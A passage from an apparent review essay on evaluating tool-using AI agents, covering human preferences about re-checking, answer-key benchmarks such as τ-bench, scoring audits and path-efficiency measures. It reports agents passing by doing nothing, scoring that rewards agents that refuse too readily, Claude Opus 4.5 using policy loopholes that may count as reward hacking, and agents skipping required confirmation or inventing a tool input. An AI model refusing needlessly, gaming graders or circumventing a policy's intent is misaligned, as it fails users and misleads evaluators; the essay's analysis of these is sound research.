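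But people find some questions worth answering. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people use an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing a smart lock. Half received a recommendation immediately. The other half first answered two questions about their preferences, such as whether they would install the lock themselves, and then received a recommendation that took their answers into account. Those who answered questions were more satisfied (5.3 against 4.9 on a seven-point scale) and rated the extra effort at only 2.8.

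This doesn't contradict *RideWay*, whose agents often asked bad questions. In one path, the user twice told the agent to handle the pickup, and the agent asked for the same address three times. The penalty of 0.7829 is an average over the extra messages these 24 models sent. If developers trained agents to ask only useful questions, the same annotators might penalize extra messages much less. The penalty for calls also depends on which agents were tested.

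Satisfaction can mislead too, since a path can please its user partly because the user has stopped checking it. Zheng and colleagues planted mistakes in two of the three recommendations each person saw, such as a lock that would arrive after the installation deadline. People who had answered questions accepted 52% of the flawed recommendations unchanged, while the others accepted 39%. Those who had answered questions also spent less time reviewing what they were told.

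### When people want a fresh call

Annotators in *RideWay* judged checks the agent had already made, while *Temporal Blindness in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar et al., 2025) asked people whether an agent should make a check. In each conversation, the agent has already looked something up, such as the queue at airport security, and the user later asks a question that depends on that result. The agent can answer from the earlier result or call the tool again.

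The team varied how much time had passed. For fast-changing information such as share prices, the typical gaps were three seconds, three minutes and three hours. For slow-changing information such as baggage rules, they were three minutes, three days and three months. The gap is one of the facts a judge needs to decide whether a second lookup is worthwhile, but it doesn't show how serious a mistake would be.

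In the first version of the study, six people judged each case, and the team kept only the cases where at least five gave the same clear answer. That left 1,379 of 2,175 cases, or 63%. In the other 37%, people were divided or unsure even though they knew exactly how old the information was.

The enlarged version offered four answers: reply directly, call the tool, or lean slightly towards either. The team averaged these on a scale from 0 (reply directly) to 3 (call the tool) and dropped cases with uncertain preferences, which left 3,016 of 5,592. An average can't show whether a case is uncertain because people have weak preferences or because they disagree sharply. It is 1.5 if three people lean towards a reply and three lean towards a call, but also if three firmly want a reply and three firmly want a call.

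Cheng and colleagues report an alpha of 0.857 for agreement between annotators directly after describing the filter, but they don't say whether they calculated it before or after dropping the uncertain cases. If they used all 5,592 cases, the alpha would suggest that people rarely took opposite sides and that most of the dropped cases were ones where everybody hesitated. If they used only the 3,016 that remained, it would be high largely because they had removed the cases on which people might disagree. Until they clarify this, the 0.857 is weak evidence that people agree about when to check.

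They also discarded surveys from people who repeatedly contradicted themselves, for example by wanting a fresh call after a short gap but not after a long one. This is a sensible way to remove mistakes, since nobody has a principled reason to trust older information more than newer information.

The remaining preferences follow a pattern. Training five small models on them brought the models' choices much closer to people's in scenarios that had not appeared in training. People seem to share a rule about stale information in the clear cases, which make up somewhat more than half of the total.

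### Whether people reward work they can see

An expert might also prefer a cross-checking path because visible effort makes an answer seem better. Votes on language models that search the web appear to support this. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that users favoured answers with more citations, and that irrelevant citations were associated with votes almost as strongly as supporting ones. But this is a correlation, and answers with many citations may be better in other ways, so it can't show whether users were responding to visible effort or to quality.

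*Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) could hold the answer fixed by using votes from compar:IA, a French government website where visitors compare two anonymous chatbots. When a visitor's opening request matched one that a model had already answered, the site randomly chose whether to show the stored answer all at once or have the model write a new one, which appeared on screen as the model produced it. The study could therefore track votes on 265 texts that visitors had seen both ways.

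The same text won 57% of the votes that picked a winner when it appeared gradually on screen, but 29% when it appeared all at once. Voters also called the instant version less complete, more superficial and more often incorrect.

Among answers that unfolded on screen, slower ones didn't win detectably more often, and each doubling of the wait made visitors about 1.3 percentage points less likely to ask a second question. Chen and colleagues connect this with Buell and Norton's 2011 experiments on simulated travel and dating websites. Users valued a site more when they watched it search, but the number of sources it searched made no difference.

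Streaming text is different from calling a tool, and we can't tell from the French votes whether people credited the effort or found unfolding text easier to read. Still, the votes are a reason to be careful when comparing paths from transcripts. An annotator for *RideWay* sees every call as another line to read, while a traveller may see the words "checking your flight" or only a pause. The annotator could therefore see an extra lookup as clutter, while a traveller could take it as a sign of care if the message appears, or as slowness if it doesn't.

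## Audits of benchmarks: what happens when one path or one end state is the answer key

*RideWay* had annotators compare paths, but most benchmarks for tool-using agents rely on an answer key. Designers write the key before any agent attempts the task, and a program or an LLM judge checks each path against it. The key may contain a whole path, a final state of the database, or a list of facts the answer should include. Grading this way takes little effort, but an agent can fail because it found a correct path the designers didn't foresee, or pass without doing anything.

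### Three rules and four paths

Suppose a user has booked a car for seven and asks, "Is that early enough for my flight? If not, move it to six." Seven is early enough, so the agent should say yes and leave the booking alone. In the designer's reference path, the agent looks up the ride, then the flight, estimates the travel time and answers.

Under sequence matching, a program compares the agent's calls with the reference path. The agent passes only if it made the same calls, with the same arguments, in the same order.

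A final-state check runs the reference path on a fresh copy of the database to get the target state, then compares the agent's final database with that state.

The third rule uses an LLM judge. Unlike ToolEval's judge, it receives a reference path as well as the request and the agent's path, with instructions that the reference is only one possible solution.

| Path | Sequence matching | Final-state check | LLM judge with reference |
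|---|---|---|---|
| Short: ride, flight, travel time, "yes" | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Reordered: flight, ride, travel time, "yes" | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Cross-checking: ride, flight, travel time, flight again, "yes" | Fail | Pass | Pass, unless the judge objects to the repeat |
| Does nothing: "yes" without any calls | Fail | Pass | Fail, if the judge looks at the calls |

Sequence matching rejects two good paths, while the final-state check accepts a guess. The agent that guessed did nothing, and it would have failed if seven had been too late, because the target would then have contained a ride at six. The LLM judge can get all four right, depending on the model and its instructions. A judge given only the final answer would also accept the guess.

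### One ending by design

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, built a final-state check into a test of customer-service agents for an online shop and an airline. A language model plays the customer, and each attempt gets a score of 1 or 0:

score = (database matches the target) × (replies contain the required text)

In one task, a customer called Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for cheaper versions. The shop allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, so she must choose. The simulated customer is instructed to prefer whichever option saves the most money, which settles a choice that two experts might otherwise disagree about. The return saves $54.04 and the exchange $41.64, so only the return is correct. The agent must also tell Mei both amounts, because she wants to compare them.

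To remove ambiguity, the team ran each task with a GPT-4 agent, read the path it took, and rewrote the customer's instructions until only one outcome seemed possible. They ran every shop task more than 40 times and rechecked the ones the agent rarely or never solved. The benchmark avoids disagreement about outcomes by giving its customers unusually precise wishes.

It also neither rewards nor penalizes cross-checking, because reading data doesn't change the database. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested this on 146 airline and banking tasks from the successor benchmark, τ²-bench, as part of *Veritas*, a project on generating scoring programs automatically. They changed the reference solutions in harmless ways, such as adding a read-only call, and the official check accepted the altered versions on every task.

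*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a telecom support desk whose customers also use tools, such as a switch for airplane mode on a simulated phone. It also added more ways to score a task. One checks a condition of the final state, for example that the customer's phone service is connected, without comparing the whole database. Another, action matching, requires every call in the reference solution to appear somewhere in the path.

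Action matching would pass the first three paths in the table and reject the guess, but it would also reject an agent that found the pick-up time in the user's calendar instead of the ride record. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) uses a less strict version, which measures the share of expected actions the agent carried out. Keren and colleagues note that the main score for most tasks excludes action checks.

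### Passing without doing anything

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes τ-bench's database comparison as rigorous and deterministic, and says it captures both whether the agent understood the task and whether it took the correct actions. That description is too generous when the target state is the same as the starting state.

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that stops immediately passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the shop tasks. An agent that output all the data passed 40% and 9.6% of them, respectively, because the text a task requires can be as trivial as "4".

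τ²-bench still has this problem. In 24 of the airline tasks that Zhang and colleagues tested, the reference solution changes nothing, and on 23 of them an agent that did nothing got full marks. They also tried near misses, in which they removed one step from the reference solution or changed one argument slightly. On 33 other tasks, the check accepted at least one near miss, and on average it caught only 53% of them. On the remaining 89 tasks, it caught every one.

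These tests show that the benchmark favours agents that refuse too readily. Such an agent passes many of the tasks in which refusal is correct, whether or not it checked the facts, and loses points only when the customer was entitled to help. Real airline scores aren't necessarily inflated by 38 points, because no serious agent stops immediately.

### How often experts reject the official verdict

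A 2026 validity audit measured how often scoring rules score agents' paths incorrectly. Three experts reviewed the requests, tool calls, results and final answers for 496 tasks from four benchmarks, and decided whether the agent had succeeded.

τ²-bench was one of the four. Another was the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), which tests whether models call functions correctly. For single requests, according to the documentation of EvalScope, a toolkit for running benchmarks, a program can parse the call and check its parameters or simply execute it. For longer conversations, the program checks the state of a simulated environment after each turn.

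The other two benchmarks, LiveMCPBench and MCP-Atlas, use LLM judges to score agents that work with Model Context Protocol tools. In LiveMCPBench, a model derives key points from the request, and the agent's path and answer are judged against them. MCP-Atlas compares the final answer with a list of factual claims.

| Benchmark | Scoring | Tasks | Experts disagreed | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, retail | Final state and required text | 112 | 11 | 9.8% |
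| MCP-Atlas | LLM judge, factual claims | 89 | 12 | 13.5% |
| BFCL v4 | Parsed calls and simulator state | 200 | 40 | 20.0% |
| LiveMCPBench | LLM judge, generated key points | 95 | 29 | 30.5% |
| Total | | 496 | 92 | 18.5% |

Replacing a program with an LLM judge evidently doesn't guarantee better or worse verdicts, since the two program-based benchmarks rank first and third in accuracy.

Scores can also be off by less than the error rate, because errors can cancel out. The experts thought τ²-bench had wrongly failed eight of the 11 disputed paths and wrongly passed the other three. Correcting all of them would raise the agent's score by 5 tasks out of 112, or 4.5 percentage points. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) reports a similar shift for the original τ-bench, where dropping shop tasks with wrong answer keys or faulty customer instructions raised the scores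 of four methods by 3.3 to 4.5 points.

### The $708 answer and the transfer to a human

In one disputed task, a customer wanted to cancel two flight reservations and asked what any other upcoming flights would cost in total. The two remaining reservations cost $402 and $306, so the agent answered $708. The agent made all five expected calls and left the database in the target state, but it failed because its reply didn't contain "1628", a total that includes reservations the customer had asked to cancel.

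The agent failed here because the designers had put the wrong number in the answer key, not because of the path it took. Any agent that added up the remaining fares correctly would have failed.

In the second case, by contrast, an agent passed without calling the return tool. A customer had asked to return two orders, and the agent transferred the customer to a human. It passed because the target database was unchanged and nothing else in the scoring required a return. The auditors think this rewards inaction.

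That may be right, but the case is less clear than the first. If the target was unchanged, the reference solution didn't process a return either. The designers may have made a mistake, or the shop's policy may have ruled out the returns and made a transfer the proper response. The auditors don't explain why the answer key included no return, so it is hard to tell whether the benchmark or the experts were wrong.

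### Trajectory lock-in

The auditors call one failure of program-based scoring "trajectory lock-in". The scoring is tied to the designer's own path, so a different path that also works loses marks. The reordered and cross-checking paths in the first table fail sequence matching for this reason.

A state check can also cause lock-in if the program runs it after every turn. Suppose a user asks for a car at seven in the morning and then, in a second message, for a reminder. The agent books the car for seven in the evening, then notices and corrects the mistake while setting the reminder. The final database is right, but the agent has already failed the check after the first turn. The auditors found that BFCL sometimes stopped a task before the agent could correct an earlier mistake. One remedy is to use milestones, which require certain intermediate results instead of certain calls.

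The audit's results don't show how many of the 92 disagreements came from lock-in. The closest figures cover 50 of BFCL's multi-turn tasks. The agent officially failed 25 of them, 20 because the state didn't match and five because it sent an empty response. But the 20 include both real failures, such as leaving out a required action, and irrelevant differences, such as punctuation. We therefore can't use the 18.5% as an estimate of how often benchmarks penalize agents for taking an unexpected path. Some of the 18.5% comes from wrong answer keys, and some from lenient or erratic judges.

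### How much weight the audit can bear

The auditors measured everything else against the experts' verdicts, but there is little information about how reliable those verdicts were. The experts settled their differences by adjudication, but the auditors don't report how often the experts differed. If the final verdicts were wrong on 5% of tasks, that alone could explain about 25 of the 92 disagreements.

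The experts also worked quickly, spending 89 hours in total, or 10.8 minutes per task. If all three reviewed every task, each spent about 3.6 minutes on it, which isn't much time to read a long path and work out what the customer was owed. The auditors also misfiled the $708 case, listing it under τ²-bench's retail tasks although it concerns flight reservations.

For each benchmark, the experts reviewed the paths of only one agent: Kimi-K2.6 on τ²-bench and MiniMax-M2.7 on the other three. The error rates could differ for an agent that makes more mistakes or finds more unusual solutions.

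The auditors are also promoting their own benchmark, Tool-Veritas (a separate project from *Veritas*). It checks the final state with a program and uses an LLM judge only for qualities a program can't check. Across 70 tasks and six models, its verdicts matched the experts' in 401 of 420 cases (95.5%). In the other 19, it failed an agent the experts would have passed. This result is better than those of all four audited benchmarks, but the auditors acknowledge that the tasks and agents were different. A team that writes both the tasks and the scoring rules can also avoid requests that are hard to score.

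Still, anyone can check that $402 and $306 add up to $708 without trusting the experts. *Veritas* supports the audit's general conclusion with another method. Zhang and colleagues built paths they knew to be right or wrong and ran them through the official scoring. They too have an interest in showing that existing scoring is flawed, because they offer a replacement.

Neither project compared two successful paths to judge which was better. The 18.5% is disagreement between experts and scoring rules about success, so it isn't evidence that experts disagree with one another about which path is better.

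### The same test, 23 times

The auditors also ran the same agent 23 times on LiveMCPBench's 95 tasks. Its score ranged from 57.9% (55 tasks) to 76.8% (73 tasks), with a mean of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 points.

With this much variation, two equally good agents run once each would score 15 or more points apart about one time in 20. A five-point lead after one run each would therefore be very weak evidence that the leading agent is better.

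The variation has at least three sources. The agent takes a different path each time, the judge's model writes new key points for every run, and the judge can grade the same borderline path differently. If one set of key points required a second source for a claim and another required only the answer, an agent's score would depend on whether that run's key points happened to require the cross-checking that one expert prefers. The auditors used the default judge, GPT-4.1-mini, which is weaker than the one LiveMCPBench's developers recommend, so a better judge might reduce the variation.

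We can compare the spread with pure chance. If each task had an independent 69.4% chance of success in every run, the standard deviation would be

√(0.694 × 0.306 ÷ 95) = 0.047, or 4.7 points

The observed 5.4 is slightly higher. Yet real scores should vary less than this, because agents nearly always solve some tasks and nearly always fail others. Something may have raised or lowered scores across whole runs, such as a tool that was offline for a day, but 23 runs are too few to be sure.

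Giving the judge the same answer twice separates its inconsistency from the agent's. Zhang and colleagues did this for 500 MCP-Atlas tasks, with the judge's randomness setting at zero, and the judge changed its verdict on 72 of them. It also rejected a correct paraphrase of the reference answer on 47 tasks. Its instructions allow numbers to be off by up to 5%, but on 100 tasks it rejected values off by 4%, and on 40 it accepted values off by 6%. Averaging several verdicts would remove the random errors, but not a consistent tendency to reject correct paraphrases.

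### A better solution, or a broken policy?

A final-state check accepts any path, but only if it leads to the one end state in the answer key. In November 2025, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* described a τ²-bench task in which this mattered. A distressed customer wanted to move a basic economy flight, which the airline's policy doesn't allow. Under the answer key, the correct response was to refuse. Claude Opus 4.5 instead planned to upgrade the ticket and then move the flight, because the policy lets any passenger change cabin and lets passengers in higher cabins change flights.

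The benchmark scored this as a failure. In its announcement, Anthropic calls the solution "insightful (and legitimate)", but adds that in other contexts a clever way around a constraint could count as reward hacking, or exploiting a rule in a way its writers didn't intend. In its 2026 guide to testing agents, Anthropic calls the solution a better one for the user.

Anthropic's system card for the model is more cautious. It describes both the upgrade and a second method, cancelling the reservation and booking a new one, as loopholes that conflict with the policy's apparent intent. When testers stated explicitly that the airline wanted to prevent every way of making a change, the model stopped using the loopholes.

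So one company has judged the same behaviour in different ways, and each judgement is reasonable from somebody's point of view. The customer gets the flight, but the airline loses some of the protection it gets from selling cheap tickets that can't be changed. An expert who thinks of the customer will pass the path and one who thinks of the airline will fail it, and reading the path more closely won't resolve the disagreement. The benchmark designers' own view is also unclear, since Yao and colleagues illustrate τ-bench with an agent that refuses to change a basic economy flight and then proposes to cancel and rebook.

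Anthropic corrected several problems in the airline tasks, including these loopholes, and tested three of its models on both versions:

| Model | Original airline tasks | Corrected airline tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.1% | 87.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.0% | 77.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 63.0% | 77.9% |

Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 score equally well on the original tasks but ten points apart on the corrected ones. The loopholes can't explain the whole difference, because Anthropic fixed other problems at the same time. Anthropic also chose the corrections, and the model it was launching gained the most from them. Anthropic submitted the fixes to the benchmark's maintainers and advises against using the original airline tasks to compare models.

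Anthropic's guide concludes that it is often better to grade what an agent produced than the path it took, and Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* gives similar advice for complex tasks. But the airline case is a poor argument for this advice, because the check did grade the result. It failed the model because that result differed from the one in the key.

Results need to be graded as carefully as paths. Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, another agent benchmark, partly because the scoring rejected "96.12" where the key had "96.124991…". After Anthropic fixed such errors and gave the agent a less restrictive setup, its score rose to 95%. The guide recommends reading the paths of failed attempts to find out whether the agent or the scoring was at fault.

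### When the path has to count

Sometimes an agent reaches the right final state in an unacceptable way. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent in τ-bench could process a return without asking the customer to confirm it. This breaks the shop's policy, but the database looks the same as it would after a proper return, so the agent passes.

Other harm leaves no trace in the final state either. An agent that opens five strangers' records before it finds the right customer has invaded their privacy, even though it only read data. An agent that cancels a hotel room and books it again ten minutes later may restore the database exactly, but it risked losing the room to someone else.

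In such cases, a designer can ban or require particular actions and leave the rest of the path free, without returning to sequence matching. Anthropic's sample test for refunds requires an identity check, and another requires a coding agent to fix a security flaw and also run the software's tests as a cross-check.

A final-state check can also enforce a required step if the step leaves a record. In one τ²-bench banking task, a customer asks about a rebate on a card fee, and the agent must verify the customer's identity. Zhang and colleagues took a successful path and removed only the call that logs the verification. The customer still gave a date of birth and address, and the resulting card application was identical, but the path failed because the database had no record of the verification.

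## Computed measures: scoring a path against many acceptable ones or the shortest one

Matching an agent's calls to a single reference path rejects good alternatives, while a final-state check ignores the path. Several benchmarks are designed to score the path without requiring one particular sequence. Some designers list events that every good path must include, some map out all the acceptable paths, and some have a computer find the shortest one. None of these measures requires people to choose between two paths, but someone still has to decide which calls a task requires, and that decision largely determines the score of a path that includes cross-checking.

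### Milestones and minefields

Lu, Holleis and colleagues (2025), in *ToolSandbox*, tested agents on 1,032 scenarios with 34 tools for messages, reminders, phone settings and similar jobs. Each scenario has milestones, which are events that must happen, and some also have minefields, which are events that must not. In one scenario, a user wants to send a text message while the phone's cellular service is off. It has four milestones:

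1. The cellular service is on.
2. The agent has searched the contacts for the right person, before or after milestone 1.
3. The agent has called the messaging tool correctly, after milestones 1 and 2.
4. The message database contains the text, addressed to the right number.

A program compares each milestone with every point in the conversation and scores their similarity from 0 to 1. It then matches milestones to points in the required order, choosing the matching with the highest average similarity. An agent that turns on the service and finds the contact, but runs out of turns before it sends anything, scores about 0.5, while a final-state check would give it 0.

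Hitting a minefield reduces the whole score to 0. One task was impossible because the agent had no way to find out the current time. GPT-4 made up a time and passed it to a tool that calculates the interval between two times. The designers had made any call to that tool a minefield, so GPT-4 scored 0.

Extra calls don't affect the score, so a short path and a longer one that cross-checks its results tie if both reach every milestone. Lu and colleagues count turns separately. GPT-4o had the highest average score, at 73.0 out of 100. Claude 3 Opus scored 69.2 but took fewer turns. Without a way to weigh points against turns, we can't tell from these figures which agent did better overall.

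Milestones can still penalize an agent for departing from the designer's path. An agent that asked the user for the phone number would miss milestone 2, even though the message would reach the right person. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that writing intermediate milestones takes deep knowledge of the tools and many rounds of revision. The scores can also reward inaction, as the airline tasks in τ-bench do. On tasks where the agent lacked a tool it needed, the small model Mistral 7B scored 76.8 and GPT-4o scored 42.0, because Mistral often failed to call any tool.

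### A map of the acceptable paths

*CORE* (Michelakis, Hadjiyiannis and Stamoulis, 2025) encodes each task as a finite automaton, a set of states and the moves allowed between them. For the airport booking, the states could record which of the three lookups the agent has done. That gives eight states, plus a ninth for the completed booking, which the agent can reach only after all three lookups. These nine states cover all six orders of the lookups and any number of repeats.

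A call either moves the agent to a new state, leaves it where it is, or breaks the rules, in which case the program records a harmful call. To score a path, the program deletes the harmless calls that left the agent where it was. It compares the rest with each "golden" path, which contains only necessary steps:

path correctness = 1 − 2*d* ÷ (*m* + *n* + *d*)

Here *m* and *n* are the lengths of the two sequences, and *d* is the number of calls that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one into the other. The agent gets its best score over all golden paths.

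In one task, the user asks the agent to check whether the terms of service include a rule against fraud and, if so, to enforce it. An agent that enforced the rule without checking made one of the two necessary calls, so its path correctness is 1 − 2 ÷ (1 + 2 + 1) = 0.5. The final state happened to be right, so the agent would have passed a final-state check.

CORE also measures whether the steps came in the right order, how many of the calls were harmful, and how early the harmful ones came. Its last measure, efficiency, counts every call:

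efficiency = length of a golden path ÷ number of calls the agent made

If the golden paths differ in length, the program uses the longest one that is no longer than the agent's own.

For the airport booking, the six-call cross-checking path would have a path correctness of 1 because the travel estimate and the second flight lookup are harmless. Its efficiency would be 4 ÷ 6 = 0.67. Since CORE reports the two scores separately, an expert who likes cross-checking could use path correctness alone, while one who prefers short paths could also consider efficiency.

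The designer could instead make the six-call path golden as well and count both checks as proper steps. Both paths would then have an efficiency of 1, which would suit people who consider them equally good. But a five-call path would score 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8, so an agent could raise its efficiency by adding a call.

Michelakis and colleagues tested eight mostly small models in simulated worlds such as a farm, a smart home and a legal department. In the legal tasks, agents reached the right final state every time, but their average path correctness was only 0.41. The older model Qwen2.5-7B made the minimum necessary calls more often than GPT-4o-mini (76.7% against 72.8%), but it also made more calls that the tasks didn't require. It averaged about four harmful calls per task against two, and its efficiency was 0.29 against 0.68.

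### Finding waste without a reference path

Someone has to verify each automaton by hand. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Final Answer*, avoid this with TRACE, a method in which an LLM judge looks for waste in the path the agent actually took. A program stores every tool call and its result in an "evidence bank". Once the agent has given a correct answer, the judge picks out the smallest set of results needed to reach it:

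efficiency = results needed for the answer ÷ all results collected

Under TRACE, an agent that collected four results and needed three scores 0.75. TRACE doesn't look for the shortest path, so an agent that takes three calls to find something one call would have returned can score 1, provided it used all three results.

To test the judge, Kim and colleagues had GPT-4o insert wasteful steps into efficient paths. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, TRACE labelled 94.6% of steps correctly, compared with 86.1% when the same model read the path without an evidence bank. On a second dataset, a whole path was scored as correct if the judge counted its wasteful steps correctly. There, the evidence bank made almost no difference (85.8% against 86.1%).

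However, one example of waste in the instructions to GPT-4o was a repeated call to "double-check" information the agent already has. The 94.6% therefore measures how well the judge finds steps that the designers had already classified as waste, not whether a user would object to them.

In one of the study's cases, GPT-4.1 and Qwen-72B both answered a question correctly. Qwen-72B made only the necessary calls. GPT-4.1 already had the key information, the name "Regency Cafe", but made another call to explore more cautiously, which lowered its efficiency. The extra call didn't change the answer, but most worthwhile checks would also look unnecessary to a grader who already knows the answer.

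Across all the questions, GPT-4.1 was slightly less efficient than Qwen-72B on average (0.933 against 0.944), but it made fewer unsupported statements. Of the four LLM judges, Claude and o3-mini rated Qwen-72B as more efficient, while Llama and GPT-4.1 itself favoured GPT-4.1. Automating the comparison hasn't removed the disagreement here, although the gap between the two agents is small.

Kim and colleagues also found that failed paths were less efficient than successful ones, and they infer that unnecessary calls make a correct answer less likely. That may be true, particularly for small models that lose track of long paths. But hard questions would produce the same pattern, because agents both search more and fail more on them.

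### From robot navigation to tool calls

The idea of comparing a path with the shortest possible one comes from robot navigation. In 2018, Anderson and colleagues proposed a measure called Success weighted by Path Length:

score = success × shortest length ÷ length travelled

If the shortest route to the kitchen is 10 metres, a robot that takes a 15-metre route scores 0.67, and one that never arrives scores 0, even if it stopped a metre from the door.

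The shortest path is harder to find for tool calls than for a floor plan. *DetourBench* (2026) solves this by making the tasks small enough for a computer to search exhaustively. Its 25 main tasks are jobs such as reviewing a drug refill, applying a customs ruling or dispatching freight. An agent opens records, which may reveal further records or supply credentials, until it has enough evidence to make a decision. Once the agent has discovered a record, it can open that record without retracing its steps. Each access adds 1 to the path length, whatever it returns.

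The computer lists every situation the agent could be in after one access, then after two, and so on, so the first success it finds must be a shortest one. A situation consists of the records opened, the credentials acquired and whether the task is over. The shortest successful paths take 9 to 20 accesses, and even the largest search took about a quarter of a second.

The same search can start from the point where an agent stopped. It then gives the residual work, the fewest further accesses that would have completed the task. With *L* for the minimum, *C* for the accesses the agent made and *R* for the residual work, the main measures are

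attainment = *L* ÷ *C*, for successful runs only

progress = 1 − *R* ÷ *L*

normalized detour = (*C* + *R* − *L*) ÷ *L*

For a task with a minimum of 6, they work out as follows:

| Run | Accesses | Residual work | Attainment | Progress | Normalized detour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds by a shortest path | 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Succeeds with three extra accesses | 9 | 0 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.5 |
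| Stops after 7, one short of the goal | 7 | 1 | None | 0.83 | 0.33 |

The run that stopped would have finished in 8 accesses, two more than the minimum of 6. Its detour is therefore 2 ÷ 6, smaller than that of the run that succeeded in 9. If an agent commits to a wrong decision that it can't reverse, further accesses wouldn't help, so the benchmark records that error separately.

### Five models on 25 tasks

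Five models attempted each task three times, for a total of 375 episodes.

| Model | Successes out of 75 | Success rate | Average attainment when successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 72 | 96.0% | 0.890 |
| Kimi K3 | 69 | 92.0% | 0.861 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 46 | 61.3% | 0.803 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 45 | 60.0% | 0.806 |
| GLM-5.2 | 44 | 58.7% | 0.836 |

GLM had the lowest success rate but the third-highest attainment. On the 13 tasks that all five models solved, it scored 0.851, ahead of Qwen at 0.829 and DeepSeek at 0.824, which suggests that it didn't rank third only because it succeeded on tasks where waste was easy to avoid. But the gaps are small, and with three attempts per task the order of these three models is uncertain.

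All five models solved eight of the tasks on every attempt, yet their attainment on each one varied by 0.07 to 0.19. The widest gap was on a software task that required at least 15 accesses, where Claude averaged 17.0 and GLM 21.7. Neither model repeated an access or made an invalid one. GLM's extra accesses went to unrelated software packages, release information and possible fixes that the task had ruled out. An expert who likes cross-checking might want an agent to look at those rejected fixes before recommending a different one. We can't tell how common such gaps are, because the designers chose tasks partly for how well they separated the models.

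Residual work distinguishes failures that a pass rate counts the same. Of the models' six failed runs in the freight task, two stopped one access short, three ran out of accesses after 85% to 95% progress, and one committed to the wrong plan.

Success and efficiency are less separate than they appear in the table, because the benchmark stops an agent at 1.5 times the minimum number of accesses, rounded up. With a minimum of 6, an agent that makes four extra accesses fails. Of the 99 failures, 95 hit this limit, 47 of them within two accesses of the goal. An agent that explores or checks a lot can therefore look unsuccessful when it is only slow. The limit also keeps attainment above about 0.64, since a successful run can't be much longer than 1.5 times the minimum. Only this limit was tried, so it is unclear how far a looser one would have narrowed the gap between 58.7% and 96.0%.

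### What the shortest path assumes

The shortest path is known only to someone who has already seen the whole task. Suppose a task has a minimum of 6, but one necessary record looks just like two useless ones. Even a perfect agent has to guess, so it will need 6, 7 or 8 accesses equally often, and its average attainment will be

(6/6 + 6/7 + 6/8) ÷ 3 = 0.87

*DetourBench* acknowledges this advantage but doesn't correct for it. It describes a detour as excess relative to the best choice in hindsight, which need not mean that any particular access was unreasonable. Claude's 0.890 might therefore be close to the best an agent could do without luck, or well below it.

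A separate experiment shows how strongly attainment depends on what an agent knows at the start. Four models tackled 40 problems that required them to find the rules in force on a particular date. One version included a sentence pointing them to a view of the rules as of that date. The other omitted the sentence, although the view was still available and the shortest path was the same length. Without the sentence, success fell by 41 percentage points. Among attempts that succeeded in both versions, attainment fell from 0.76 to 0.64. The models were equally capable in both versions, but without the sentence they had to search for the view, and the shortest path includes no steps for that search.

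These measures also count a check as excess if it only confirms a fact. This is reasonable within DetourBench, where the same access always has the same effect and nothing changes while the agent works, but a real flight database can be wrong or out of date. In the decision-theory example, a short path made one call with a 5% chance of error, and a cross-checking path made three calls with a 1% chance. Success weighted by Path Length would give them average scores of 0.95 and 0.33. These scores would be the same whether a mistake lost the user 10 or 200, although the cross-checking path is the better choice at 200. RideWay at least based its penalties for extra calls on people's votes, while this penalty comes from dividing the shortest path's length by the length of the path taken.

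Designers can avoid penalizing a check by making it a required part of the task. In DetourBench, an agent must read the evidence for a decision before making it, so the shortest path includes that step. *GroundEval* (2026) also specifies required checks and permitted evidence in advance, and scores the validity of the path separately from the correctness of the answer. For example, an agent that uses a document from 12 March to answer a question about the situation on 5 March could give a true answer but would break the rule on permitted evidence.

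This works well for an identity check that a company always requires. It helps less with the second flight lookup in the airport booking. Requiring that lookup raises the minimum from four calls to five and makes the short path incomplete. Without the requirement, the short path gets a perfect score and a path with the lookup has an attainment of 0.8. Two experts who disagree about the paths would probably disagree about the requirement too, and the program would apply one expert's view to every agent.

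### When path length becomes part of training

A penalty for length can also shape how an agent behaves, if developers train the agent on it. Xu and colleagues include one in the reward for EnvFactory, their system of practice environments:

reward = α × path match + (1 − α) × final-state match − γ × length penalty

The path match measures how closely the agent's calls follow a reference path, α sets the balance between path and final state, and γ sets the weight of the length penalty. The experiment tested five values of α. A 4-billion-parameter model got its highest score on BFCL's multi-turn tasks, 41.4%, when α was 0.5, and did worse when the reward used only the path match or only the final state. The experiment kept γ fixed, so it can't show whether the length penalty helped.

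The reference paths also discourage checking. For each request, the system generates several candidate solutions, chooses the best, and removes redundant tool calls and unnecessary messages from it. This last step is likely to remove a second lookup that only confirmed the first.

During training, a read-only check that finds nothing wrong leaves the final-state match unchanged, makes the path longer and may lower the path match. A check can raise the reward only by leading the agent to correct a mistake. Suppose each check lowers the reward by 0.02, and catching a mistake turns a worthless path into a perfect one, which adds 1. Checking raises the expected reward if it catches a mistake more than 2% of the time. EnvFactory's environments run on tested code and give each session its own database, so a repeated lookup will seldom reveal an error. An agent therefore has little reason to learn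 to check, even if it will later work with less reliable tools. The reward also doesn't depend on how much a mistake would harm the user, so it gives the agent no reason to check more carefully for a traveller than for someone who is just curious.

Training improved the models' scores. The 4-billion-parameter model's average across four benchmarks rose from 24.1 to 30.8 after it learned from example paths and then from the reward. But those benchmarks probably wouldn't reveal a decline in checking, because an agent gains little by verifying results that are correct. A more direct test would be to corrupt a small share of tool results and compare how many of the errors the agent catches before and after training.

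## Re-scoring tests: when disagreement changes which agent ranks higher

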